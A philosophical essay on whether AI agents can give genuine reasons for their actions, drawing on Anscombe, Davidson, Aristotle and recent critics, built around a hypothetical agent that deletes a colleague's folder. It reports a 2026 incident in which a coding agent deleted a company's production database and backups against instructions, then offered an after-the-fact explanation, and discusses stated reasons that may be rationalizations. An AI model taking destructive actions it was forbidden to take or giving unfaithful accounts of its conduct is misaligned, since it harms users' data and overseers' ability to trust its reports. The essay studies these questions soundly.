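# Whether AI Systems Can Give Reasons for Their Own Actions

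## What it is to give a reason for one's own action

To give a reason for one's own action is to say what consideration led one to do it. People do this often, mostly without effort, and Aristotle thought the capacity behind it distinguished humans from other animals. Computer programs now carry out instructions given in ordinary language, and they answer in the same language when someone asks why they did something. Whether such an answer gives a reason in the sense that a person's answer does is partly a question for experiment and partly one for the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them.

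Suppose an office runs an AI agent, a program that carries out plain-English instructions by operating other software. Someone tells it to free space on a shared disk, and it deletes a colleague's folder. When the colleague asks why, the agent answers that the folder looked unused. The answer is relevant and easy to understand, but it may be a bad reason for deleting the folder, and it may not be why the agent deleted it.

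### Kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. The fact that a disk is nearly full is a normative reason to delete a folder, but the fact that the folder belongs to somebody else is a normative reason to leave it alone, and may outweigh the first. The operative reason is the consideration on which the agent in fact acted, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls the motivating reason. The stated reason is the one the agent gives when asked.

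The encyclopedia's example is a chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in its favour, and may also be what motivates her. But a corrupt chancellor might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The normative reason still exists, but it plays no part in what she does. If she then tells parliament that she introduced the tax to reduce obesity, her stated reason is a rationalization, because it makes the act look sensible but she did not act on it.

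The reason given in the folder case can fail in the same ways. If the colleague had opened the folder that morning, it was not unused, so disuse was no reason to pick it, though the agent may still have acted on the belief that it was unused. If the folder had been untouched for two years but the agent picked it because it was the largest on the disk, the stated reason is true, and even fairly good, but it is a rationalization.

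Explaining an action also differs from justifying it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but the reason he acts on is her supposed infidelity, which is about her and not his beliefs. Nothing justifies the killing, since she was faithful, and infidelity would hardly have justified it either. An agent that says "it looked unused" could be justifying the deletion or explaining it. If the agent is making a claim about the folder, it is defending the deletion, and the colleague can reply by pointing to this morning's edits. If it is reporting how it classified the folder, it explains the deletion without justifying it. Some explanations cite no reason of the agent's. A cleaning script that removes every file older than ninety days would also have deleted the folder, and its programmer could explain why, but nobody would expect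 the script to justify the deletion.

Whether an action is justified also depends on which facts are considered. The philosopher Judith Thomson gives the example of someone who comes home and flips the light switch, which by a freak coincidence burns a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person should not have flipped the switch, but given what the person knew, flipping it was fine. An agent that checked the dates on the folder but relied on a faulty log would have this milder defence, based on what it knew, while an agent that never checked would not.

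### Anscombe's question

Only some of what a person does invites a request for reasons. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach, which starts from a question one person asks another, strikingly social.

"Why?" can ask for evidence, a cause, or a reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention*, distinguishes these with short examples. If someone announces that the cafeteria is serving french fries and explains that it was on the sign, the explanation is evidence for the announcement. If the lights go out because of a blown fuse, the fuse is a cause. If a man walks out of a lecture because he needs more coffee, that is his reason for walking out, and Anscombe is concerned with this sense. A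 technician can explain why a folder is missing by citing a failed disk, but an agent explaining why it deleted the folder has to cite something that counted in favor of deleting it.

Anscombe explains the relevant sense of "Why?" partly through the replies people use to reject the question. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects it, as does someone who says the movement was involuntary, like the spasm people sometimes have when falling asleep. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question but has no reason to give.

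One action also has many true descriptions, and the question "Why?" can apply under one but not another. The agent deleted a folder, which freed forty gigabytes and destroyed the only copy of some survey data. If nothing available to the agent showed that the copy was the only one, it can answer "Why did you destroy the only copy?" by saying that it did not know it was doing that. "Why did you delete the folder?" still applies. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down, thereby working a pump, thereby filling a house's water supply, thereby poisoning the people inside. She orders the descriptions so that each later one gives an intention with which he does the earlier ones. She then imagines the man protesting that he knew about the poison but did not care about it and was only doing his job, and asks whether he can settle what his intentions were just by saying what they were.

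*Intention* also provides a way to check a stated reason without relying only on the person's word. Someone cannot do one thing with the intention of bringing about another while accepting that the first will not bring about the second. If we tell the disk agent, before it acts, that the folder is only a shortcut and takes up no space, and it accepts this but deletes the folder anyway, then it is not deleting the folder to free space, whatever it says afterwards.

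Speaks sets out some of the gaps in Anscombe's test. As he reconstructs it, an agent who acts intentionally knows, without observation, both what he is doing and what is causing him to do it. But self-deceived people act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why. And a drunk man may know that he is falling, and that dizziness is making him fall, without falling on purpose. Anscombe's question is therefore more useful for identifying what kind of answer is appropriate than for establishing whether the answer is true.

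### Davidson's "because"

When the philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were sure that reasons could not be causes. In their view, "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, did not name a cause of the kneeling. They thought a causal explanation shows that an event falls under a law, as the behaviour of gases explains a whistling kettle, whereas a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern of sensible behaviour.

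Davidson's objection was that fitting is not enough. Someone may have a reason to do a thing, and go ahead and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it", in the passage that Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes. Take someone who vacuums early in the morning and has two reasons for it: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Both make sense of the vacuuming. The person may nevertheless have acted on only one of them. Davidson's answer was that the operative reason is the one that caused the act, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* reports his view, there is no other way to pick it out. By a reason he meant a pair of mental states, a desire or similar attitude together with a belief about how to satisfy it. (He also used "rationalize" for any explanation by reasons,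 true ones included. A rationalization in the sense used here is a stated reason that was not the operative one.)

The disk agent also had two considerations before it: nobody had touched the folder for two years, and it was the largest on the disk. Varying one at a time could help show which of them affected its choice. An experimenter could offer the agent an equally large folder that someone opened yesterday, then a small one that nobody has opened for years, and see what it deletes. Reading the agent's answer more closely or judging how reasonable it sounds would not show this. Experimenters often use this method to test faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the behaviour. The method can miss a consideration's influence when either one would have been enough alone, because removing one then changes nothing even if it had contributed.

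Davidson knew that causation alone is not enough. He describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and fit it exactly, but he did not let go intentionally. A machine can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent marks the folder as unused and so tries to copy its path into a list of questions for the colleague, but garbles the command and deletes the folder. The reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and nobody has found an easy account of what that way is.

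Some philosophers reject the causal view. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, holds that several of them have met Davidson's challenge, but still defends the causal view because people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a huge coincidence if reasons did not cause actions. Most philosophers now also deny that reasons are mental states, and take them to be facts or propositions, such as the proposition that the folder is unused. However these two disputes are settled, anyone who claims that the agent deleted the folder because it was unused must still explain the "because", as Davidson demanded.

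There is also a dispute about whether the word "reason" applies here at all. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it does not, at least for the methods used to explain the classifications of opaque models. If reasons are causes, it is unclear how the internal states of such a model could amount to regarding something as favouring a decision. If explaining by reasons means showing what made a decision seem good from the decider's own point of view, the decider needs recognisable concerns and beliefs, and Graff finds none in these models. His argument is about classifiers with an explanation method attached. An agent that pursues a task over many steps and answers questions about it is a harder case, though one would still have to show what its concerns consist in.

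### How a language model acts and explains itself

The agent in the example runs on a language model, a neural network that continues text. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the fragment that came next more probable. In a later stage, people or automatic checks (such as whether a piece of code runs) score the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In use, the system picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get probabilities for the next one.

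Many models write a chain of thought, text that works through the task, before they answer or act. A model acts by writing a command in a set format. Ordinary software around the model detects the command, runs it, and pastes the result into the text.

In the folder case, the text begins with the instruction to free space. The model writes a command that lists the folders with their sizes and dates, and the list comes back. The model then writes a few lines saying that the disk is almost full, that this folder is large and two years old, and that it is probably safe to remove. It then writes the command to delete the folder, and the software runs it. The colleague's question is later added to the text, and the model continues from there, fragment by fragment, writing that the folder looked unused.

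The deletion and the explanation are separate outputs. The same network produced both, and it can normally still use the earlier lines and some of the intermediate values it computes from them, so the explanation may well draw on what led to the deletion, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this. The training text contains many explanations of why people deleted old files, and feedback can reward an answer for sounding sensible to whoever scores it. A different model, given the same transcript, could write the same sentence about a deletion in which it had no part. The chain of thought, unlike the explanation, comes before the command and so could have influenced it, but the order alone does not show that it did.

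Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. A chain of thought that guides a model's action is like the shopper's list. An explanation the model composes afterwards from the transcript is like the detective's, though the colleague who asked for it will probably assume that it guided the action.

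A similar real case occurred in April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that, according to the founder of the software company PocketOS, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had run into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. When the founder asked how this could have happened, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not verified this, according to the text printed in Tom's Guide's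 *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. The press called the reply a confession. It fits the events, but it is also close to what a contrite engineer would write, so it would read much the same whether or not such a guess had produced the command.

### The parts of reason-giving

People who give reasons for their actions do several things at once, and a machine might do only some of them.

- It acts on a reason. The folder's disuse leads to the deletion in the right way, and not by a slip like the climber's.
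- It states the reason that operated, even where a more presentable one is to hand.
- It knows that reason. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, observes that people typically know their own reasons in a distinctively first-personal way, and Davidson added that they usually have no evidence for them and make no observations, though they can be wrong. A system that works out its reason from its own log knows it only as an outsider would.
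- It judges whether the reason is a good one, which may mean asking whether freeing the space was worth the risk to somebody's data.
- The reason binds it afterwards. If disuse justified this deletion, the agent should treat the next unused folder alike, or else take the claim back.
- It answers for the reason to other people. The colleague can demand a justification, reject it, and hold someone to the consequences.

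### Barriers, limits and faults

When a machine fails at one of these, the failure may reveal little about machines in general, whereas a principled barrier would stop every possible machine from giving reasons. Someone might argue, for instance, that only a living thing can act for a reason and that no machine could be alive. False explanations from present models, however many, would not establish such a claim, but one machine that did what the claim rules out would refute it, provided people could agree that the machine had really done it. The question therefore has to be settled mostly by argument, and a useful check is whether the argument would also rule out people. An argument based only on the fact that machines sometimes misstate their reasons, for example, has to account for self-deceived people, who do the same.

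Some limits are specific to how a particular kind of system is designed. If a system keeps no trace of what it weighed, practice will not enable it to look that information up, and engineers would have to give it a record. Researchers can test for such a limit by examining how the system is built and by comparing whether its explanations are more accurate in a version with access to the record than in one without.

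A present fault is something that existing systems do badly and that better training or a repair could fix without changing the design. Experimenters find such faults by measurement, and their figures apply to the models and conditions they tested. If a fault shrinks from one generation of models to the next, it was never a barrier. Persistence through every attempted fix suggests a limit of the design but does not prove one.

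An agent that cites disuse when size actually drove its commands might be a case of any of these. If training it on checked explanations corrects the error, the agent had a fault. If nothing helps until engineers build a model with access to what drove its commands, the design was the problem. If some argument showed that disuse and size could only be causes of what a machine does, and never its reasons, then even an accurate answer to the colleague would not have given a reason.

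## Aristotle on reason as the human capacity

Aristotle wrote no treatise on how people give reasons for what they do, so readers have to piece his view together from passages on politics, ethics, craft and the nature of powers, most of which he wrote to settle other questions. The Greek word logos connects these passages. It can mean speech, reason, or the account someone gives of a thing. Philosophers now use the passages to describe what machines lack, and two philosophers argue from Aristotle that no machine could have practical wisdom, the ability to judge rightly what to do in a particular case. If they are right, machines face a barrier in principle to at least one part of reason-giving.

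### Speech and the human function

In the *Politics*, Aristotle compares humans with bees and other animals that live in groups. Many animals have a voice, which they use to signal pleasure and pain to one another. Only humans have speech, which he thinks is for setting out what is useful and harmful, and therefore what is just and unjust. A dog yelps when somebody steps on its paw, but a person whose foot is stepped on can also complain that the other person should have looked where he was going, and the other person can dispute this. Aristotle thinks beings who share a sense of good and evil, just and unjust, form families and states, so he treats speech from the start as something people use with each other.

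A language model writes fluently about fairness and harm. If it feels neither pleasure nor pain, it has speech but lacks what Aristotle calls voice, the expression of those feelings. Aristotle had no occasion to consider this combination, because all the speakers he knew were animals. But he also ties speech to a sense of the just and unjust, and a system could presumably write about justice without having that sense.

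In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the work peculiar to human beings, as playing the flute is to a flute-player. He sets aside nutrition and growth, because plants have them, and perception, because horses and oxen have it. This leaves a life of activity guided by reason. He adds that one part of us has reason in that it obeys reason, and another in that it possesses reason and thinks. An agent that carries out a sensible instruction might have reason only in the obeying sense.

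Aristotle identifies reason as the human capacity by eliminating the capacities that humans share with the other living things he knew. His argument does not rule out a machine that could reason about what to do, but if one did, reason would no longer be peculiar to humans.

### Knowing why

Early in the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes how knowledge grows. Animals perceive, and some of them remember. In humans, many memories of the same thing form experience, and experience gives rise to art, meaning skilled knowledge such as medicine or building. A healer with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and several others when they had a certain illness. A healer with the art judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, for example phlegmatic people with burning fevers. Both know that the remedy works, but only the healer with the art knows why.

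Aristotle says that experienced people succeed more often than people who have only theory, because a doctor has to cure a particular person, such as Callias, and not mankind in general. He still ranks master craftsmen above manual workers because the masters know the causes of what they do, and he takes the ability to teach as the sign of knowledge. Manual workers, he writes, act without knowing what they do, "as fire burns", except that fire acts by nature and they act by habit. This is contemptuous and surely false of most labourers, but it describes one way of failing to give reasons, which is to do the right thing reliably without being able to say why it is right.

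Language models do well on this test, at least outwardly. A model can explain why people should check a folder's edit dates before deleting it. But the "why" in this chapter concerns why a remedy works, whereas the colleague who lost a folder asked why the agent deleted it. Being able to teach shows that someone has an explanation, but not that they acted on it. A doctor who can teach the whole theory of fevers may have written this morning's prescription out of habit, or because a drug company paid for it.

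In the same chapter, Aristotle says that art comes to people through experience, when many particular notions produce one universal judgement. He does not explain how a learner takes this step, so he gives no reason to think that a system that starts from many examples cannot reach universal judgements too.

### Powers that work both ways

Later in the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle divides powers into rational and non-rational ones. Something hot can only heat, but medicine can produce either health or disease. He explains that a rational power rests on an account of something, and the same account covers both the thing and its absence, so a doctor who knows what health is also knows how to take it away.

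Aristotle says that desire or will (*prohairesis*, usually translated as "choice" in his ethics) determines which of two opposites a rational power produces. When something hot meets something it can heat, it must heat it. If a rational power worked the same way, it would have to produce health and disease in the same patient at once, so something else must decide between them. Once the agent decisively desires one of the opposites, and the circumstances are right, it must do it. A rational power is therefore compatible with necessity, and the fact that a machine's output follows strictly from its input and internal state does not by itself show that the machine lacks such a power.

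Outwardly, the disk agent's abilities can be used for opposite ends. It could use what it has learned about files to back up a folder or destroy it, and what it has learned about software to close a security hole or open one. The doubt is about what decides between these uses. In the office, the agent acted on somebody else's instruction to free space. A human assistant also acts on instructions, but wants something in doing so, perhaps to keep the job. Aristotle would have quickly answered the question of whether anything in a machine amounts to wanting, because he says that rational powers must be in a living thing. His only support for this is that the account resides in a soul that can start movement. Later philosophers offered more, including arguments that the intellect is immaterial.

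### Deliberation, choice and character

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes choice from voluntary action. Children, animals, and adults acting on the spur of the moment all act voluntarily, but they do not choose, because choice follows deliberation. People deliberate about things they can bring about and whose outcome is uncertain. Nobody deliberates about the solstices or about finding treasure, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians.

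Aristotle describes deliberation as working backwards from an end. A doctor takes healing as his end and deliberates only about how to bring it about. If several means would work, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to achieve that, and continues until he reaches something he can do now. He then acts in the reverse order, starting with the last step he found. Aristotle compares the search to the analysis of a geometrical construction. It can fail, for instance when the plan needs money that he can't get. It also has to stop at facts we settle by perception, such as whether this is bread and whether it has been baked properly.

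The agent in the office could reason in the same way. To free space, it needs to delete something large. To do that safely, it needs to find something nobody needs, and to find that, it can list the folders by date. In the order the agent would take them, these steps give a series of answers to "Why?", much like those in Anscombe's case of the man at the pump. Programmers have for decades written planning programs that search back from a goal, so machines can do this part of practical reasoning.

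For Aristotle, choice requires desire as well as deliberation. He defines it as deliberate desire for things in our own power, and in Book VI he calls it either desiring reason or reasoning desire. In a good choice the reasoning is true, the desire is right, and the desire pursues what the reasoning affirms. He says that intellect by itself moves nothing. A planning program has a goal because someone typed it in, and it is far from clear that such a goal is a desire.

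In Book VI, Aristotle says that practically wise people deliberate well about the good life in general, and not just about what makes for health or strength. This seems to conflict with the claim that people deliberate only about means, which might suggest that ends lie beyond reason. One way to reconcile the two claims is that ends are often vague, so people have to work out what they amount to. A doctor takes for granted that he should heal, but he is reasoning about that end when he works out what healing would mean for a ninety-year-old patient who wants to go home.

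Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from science, which demonstrates things that could not be otherwise, and from art, which makes a product separate from the act of making it. Practical wisdom concerns action, which need not produce anything further because acting well is itself the end. He gives the Athenian statesman Pericles as an example of practical wisdom because Pericles could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

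In Book II, Aristotle asks what it takes to act justly rather than merely do what a just person would do. The agent must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and lasting character. A craft requires less, since a sentence can be grammatical even if the writer got it right by luck or copied it from someone else. Someone who repays a loan only because a witness is watching does a just thing, but not as a just person would. He can cite a good reason for repaying it, but like the corrupt chancellor with her sugar tax, he did not act on that reason.

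Much of what people want from AI is the kind of thing crafts produce, such as a good translation or a program that runs. The quality of these products doesn't depend on how they were made. A stated reason for an action is different because it is a claim about how the action came about.

### Tools that do their own work

Aristotle imagined something like automation. In Book I of the *Politics* he calls an assistant a tool that takes the place of several other tools. He writes that if each tool could do its own work, either when ordered or by perceiving in advance what to do, with shuttles weaving by themselves and plectra playing lyres, craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. An agent that frees disk space on request would do its work when ordered, and one that detected the disk filling up and acted before anyone asked would perceive in advance what to do. Aristotle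 does not suggest that such tools would have reason, which he also denied to the people they would replace.

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), the classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas examine that denial. They explain that a "natural slave" is supposed to share in reason enough to perceive it but not to possess it. He can learn a complex series of steps towards a goal his master has set, but cannot deliberate or grasp the right reasons for the goal. Many people would describe an instruction-following machine this way. But the theory fails on its own evidence. Aristotle admitted that observers could not tell a natural slave from anyone else, and the slaves around him used language, felt pleasure and pain, and reasoned about means. Ober and Tasioulas think Aristotle persuaded himself of the theory because his ideal community needed the labour.

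The parallel shows that people who depend on a servant's work have a motive to find the servant's reason defective. It is not evidence that machines reason, since slaves were human beings like their masters. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that people should build intelligent tools to serve human ends but should not try to create machines with human reason, and that if people did create such machines, it would be wrong to use them as tools.

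### What a reason-giver must be able to do

Someone who gives reasons for acting would, by the standards of these passages, have to do the following.

- Say what is harmful or unfair about something, and share with others the sense of harm and unfairness that such talk expresses.
- Know why an action works as well as that it works, and be able to teach it.
- Have knowledge that would serve equally for the opposite action, with the agent's own desire or choice deciding between them.
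- Reason back from an end to something that can be done now.
- Act knowingly, for the reason that makes the act right, and do so from a lasting disposition.
- Judge what this case requires when the usual principles give no answer or a bad one.

The list sets strict conditions on motive but includes little about how someone finds out which motive they acted on. Aristotle observes that people can be ignorant of what they are doing, whom they are doing it to, or what they are doing it with, as when a man thinks a pointed spear has a button on it. He adds that nobody could be ignorant of who is acting, "for how could he not know himself?" He does not ask whether a man who knows who he is might still be wrong about why he acted.

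### Ober and Tasioulas on the models of 2024

When Ober and Tasioulas compare humans with machines, they describe a human capacity that closely matches reason-giving. A person whose belief or choice is challenged can understand the challenge, discuss it with the challenger, and explain the belief or choice by the reasons she thinks justify it. She can do this partly because the two share a world and can appeal to things they both understand, such as the result of an experiment or a telling personal experience. She can also step back from her inclinations and from social pressure and consider all the reasons on either side. Ober and Tasioulas hold that people have this capacity even though they often use it badly, through prejudice, self-interest or carelessness.

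Ober and Tasioulas denied that the language models of their day, such as GPT-4, had the human capacity for reason. They argued that those models shared neither our biology nor a life in our world, and generated probable continuations of text. The models also invented facts, lacked "anything approaching" common sense, and made spectacular errors that no normal person would make. Ober and Tasioulas added that even people who believe human-level AI will arrive soon think of intelligence as efficiency in reaching a given goal, and leave out the ability to ask whether one should pursue that goal.

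Part of this is now out of date. Agents still make spectacular errors, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026, but they also get through long software jobs in which they have to notice and repair their own mistakes. A system with nothing approaching common sense could hardly do that. Describing a model as a source of probable text was already incomplete in 2024, and it has become more so as developers train models on whether they succeed at tasks. The claim that models share no world with us is also too simple now. The colleague and the disk agent can both open the same log and see that somebody edited the folder this morning, and each can cite that fact against the other. As for goals, current models can object to an instruction on ethical grounds, but tests are needed to establish whether they weigh such objections well or are moved by them.

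The remarks about biology and upbringing still hold, but it is unclear how much reason-giving depends on either. Ober and Tasioulas quote the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wondered how much of what we call intelligence presupposes the rest of human nature. They also borrow an example in which a soldier who defuses a bomb has courage but a robot that does the same does not, because it feels no pain and does not fear death. That seems right about courage, which is a virtue in the face of fear, but it is harder to see why an AI system would need fear to explain accurately and honestly why it deleted a folder.

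Their claim is about existing AI systems and near successors. They call it foolhardy to set a priori limits on what AI might do, and they mention several ways machines might come to understand and reason about action: more data and computing power, language models built into robots that deal with the physical world, or some method nobody has yet invented.

One argument is that if human morality depends on human nature, a being with a different nature could hardly be subject to it or attuned to it. Its proponents cite the Olympian gods, who behave badly by human standards. Aristotle's definition of practical wisdom also concerns what is good or bad for human beings. But a vet can know what is good for a horse without sharing its nature. If a machine lacked practical wisdom about human affairs, the mere fact that it is not human would not explain why.

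### Groff and Symons's argument

Aristotle also founded formal logic, and for that reason Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, counts him as an ancestor of AI. If all bananas are four-legged and everything four-legged is a runner, then all bananas are runners. This inference is valid despite its absurd premises because validity depends on an argument's form rather than its content, so a machine can apply the same pattern to any subject. Kakas accepts that strict deduction suits mathematics better than conduct. He proposes to formalise a looser kind of reasoning, in which new considerations can overturn a conclusion, and he recommends Aristotle's practical ethics as a model for designing AI.

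Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, reach the opposite view. Their argument goes like this.

1. Good character and practical wisdom are different things. People of good character have the right reactions and want to do right. To have full virtue they must also be able to work out what the right thing is when it is not obvious.
2. Good character shows itself in habits, and habits are regular: in circumstances of a certain kind, the person does an act of a certain kind. A machine might learn such regularities from a large set of praiseworthy decisions.
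3. The circumstances of action are particular and always changing, so any principle will sometimes meet a case in which one ought to break it. A wise person can tell when, and what to do instead.
4. No set of if-then rules therefore captures practical wisdom. Length and complexity are not the obstacle. There is a short rule that always holds, "do what the phronimos would do" (the phronimos is the practically wise person), but applying it takes the very wisdom in question.
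5. Whatever a machine does comes from rules that programmers wrote, from heuristics that they trained it to follow, or from probabilities derived from its training examples.
6. So no machine can have practical wisdom.

Groff and Symons grant the second step only for the sake of argument. They call the morality it would achieve "nice teenager level", after a remark by the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse that virtuous adults have something nice adolescents lack.

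Groff and Symons give examples of conflicts between values. In one, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums, but a band he has wanted to hear all his life is playing a day's journey away. A teenager may insist that a promise is a promise, and Groff and Symons expect a machine to be just as unable to rank the promise against the concert. In medicine, respect for the individual patient sometimes matters more than fairness across a population, and sometimes less. A system trained on examples of both principles would seem to need a third set of examples to know which one to apply, and then perhaps something further to rank what it learned from those. Groff and Symons also report that Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind trained to follow a list of rules, could follow them fairly reliably but had no way to decide between two that conflicted.

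### From "no rule" to "no trained system"

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, and by then "rule" has changed its meaning. When Ober and Tasioulas say, with Aristotle, that practical wisdom is not the mechanical application of rules, they mean principles that someone could state and then apply without judgement. Developers give a trained network only a procedure that adjusts its millions or billions of numbers, not principles of that kind.

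Recognising a cat in a photograph shows the difference. Ober and Tasioulas recount that engineers who tried to write rules for tasks like this found them too rigid. Networks trained on labelled pictures later did well at these tasks, even though no one can write down a usable rule for what a cat looks like.

Aristotle claims that no list of stated principles is enough to identify, in every situation, the acts that a wise person would accept. Ober and Tasioulas stress that there are often several acceptable answers. Groff and Symons need a much stronger claim, that no trained system could choose acceptable acts about as reliably as a wise person does. That may be true, but it does not follow from Aristotle's claim.

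Someone could answer that the trained network is itself a rule, since its parameters fix how probable each output is for any given input, though this rule is enormously long and nobody could read it as moral advice. But the same argument would then apply to people. If a brain works by physical law, an equally long and unreadable rule describes what it will do, and we do not conclude from this that Pericles lacked practical wisdom.

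Learning from a finite set of examples does not separate machines from people either. Wise people learned from a limited number of cases, and Groff and Symons say that such people had to cultivate their wisdom over time. The regress over ranking seems to apply to people too. If a system needs further training to decide between respect and fairness, a person should need a further standard, and then another to apply that one. If a wise person can instead judge the case as a whole, Groff and Symons would have to show why a network trained on whole cases, including ones where the two principles conflict, could not.

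Groff and Symons's worry about conformity is harder to dismiss. Training pushes a system towards outputs that are common in its examples or that people approve of, and if those people are unwise, the system will learn to be unwise too. Groff and Symons say that a machine learning system cannot reflect critically on the principles behind its training. A language model can certainly write criticism of those principles, but if the criticism never changes what the model does, they are right that it lacks the kind of reflection that matters.

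Groff and Symons would probably reply that practical wisdom does not consist in which actions are chosen. Someone of good character may do the wise thing by luck or reflex, which they compare to holding a true belief that isn't knowledge. A machine whose choices always fell within W(s) would match the output of practical wisdom without having it. On their view, practical wisdom is a power, a capacity for a certain kind of activity, and no description in terms of regular sequences, strict or probabilistic, can capture its exercise. Describing it as a regularity, such as "reliably identifies the correct course of action", leaves out how the wise person does it.

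This answer protects the conclusion, but it also means that no test of machines' choices can count against the argument, since machines may choose perfectly and still lack the power. The geranium example, by contrast, implied that machines would choose badly when values conflict, which tests can check. Groff and Symons also hold that artefacts have powers just as natural substances do, and that an account of a thing's regularities can be adequate as a description while getting its real nature wrong. A trained network is an artefact, so they need to explain why it could not have this power behind its regular behaviour. Pointing out that its behaviour comes from training is not enough, because a wise person's judgement also comes from upbringing and practice.

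Groff and Symons could say that human judgement, unlike anything a network does, is not regular at any level of description, but many philosophers would reject that claim. They acknowledge that the dominant metaphysics among analytic philosophers treats causation, and with it human agency, as made up of regular sequences. They argue that anyone who accepts this metaphysics must deny that even humans have practical wisdom as Groff and Symons understand it.

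## Arguments that no machine could act for reasons

Groff and Symons start from a contested account of practical wisdom. Other arguments that no machine could act for reasons start instead from physical causation, the versatility of human speech, the meaning of symbols, a theorem in logic, or the nature of addition.

Arguments that no machine could act for reasons can be judged partly by whether they would also rule out brains, which are physical too. A defender can accept that result, but only by holding that people reason with something besides their brains. It also matters whether giving reasons requires what the argument denies to machines. A machine that was not conscious, or could not prove some theorem, might still tell a colleague accurately why it deleted her folder.

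### Mechanical causation

When the disk agent deletes the folder, voltages make transistors switch, and earlier voltages cause those voltages. An engineer could trace the whole sequence without mentioning disuse or free space. If the physical causes are enough to produce the deletion, a reason seems to add nothing. But someone acts for a reason only if it makes a difference to what they do, so the agent seems not to have acted for a reason.

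Davidson's view that reasons are causes rejects one assumption behind these arguments, that an event with a cause cannot also have a reason, but it does not explain how a consideration could be among the causes of what a machine does. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) gives the example of carrying one, which an old mechanical adding machine does by turning a gear and an electronic one does by sending a pulse. "It carried one" explains why the next column came out right on either machine. This explanation does not compete with one that cites the gear or the pulse, because turning the gear or sending the pulse is how that machine carries one. Disuse could explain the deletion in the same way, if some pattern of activity in the network registered that the folder was unused and the deletion depended on that pattern.

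Researchers can look for such patterns. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) hold that an internal state represents something only if it reliably carries information about it and later processing uses that information. In their example, the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" has to agree with "keys", not the nearer word "cabinet". Researchers can train a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. When researchers erased this information, the model became worse at choosing the verb. A similar experiment on disuse could show that the consideration affected the deletion, but not that it did so "in the right way", which is the condition missing in Davidson's example of the climber.

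People often simplify the argument from causation to the claim that a language model only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. People who argue this way mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does, and they overlook the later training for other objectives. The same reasoning would imply that people only reproduce, because natural selection favoured whatever spread their genes.

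Another version of the argument accepts that there are reasons behind what a machine does, but holds that they are the programmer's. This fits the script that removes every file older than ninety days. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise. He also proposed machines that learn, and expected their teachers to be largely ignorant of what went on inside them. Today's neural networks fit that description. Their developers never considered the colleague's folder, so if it was deleted because it was unused, that reason was not theirs.

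The argument from causation would also rule out brains acting for reasons, since nerve cells fire because of earlier physical events too. Some philosophers welcome this conclusion. In *Against Materialism*, Plantinga argues that if people were material objects, a belief about a lost war would be some kind of event in the nerves, and that no material event can be about anything. But that is a separate claim from the argument from causation, which gives no ground for treating a machine differently from a brain. If the argument did succeed, it would also rule out giving reasons for one's own actions, because an agent that does not act for reasons has no such reasons to report.

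### Descartes's two tests

In part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagines machines that look and move like people, and gives two tests for telling them from real people. The first test is language. He says a machine might cry out when someone touches it in one place and ask what they want when they touch it in another, but it could not arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever people say to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test is action. He says a machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, which would reveal that it was not acting from knowledge.

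Descartes, in the translation quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy* (Morioka, 2023), calls reason "a universal instrument", whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He argues that human situations vary so much that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements to cope with them all. In his time, the phrase meant impossible for all practical purposes.

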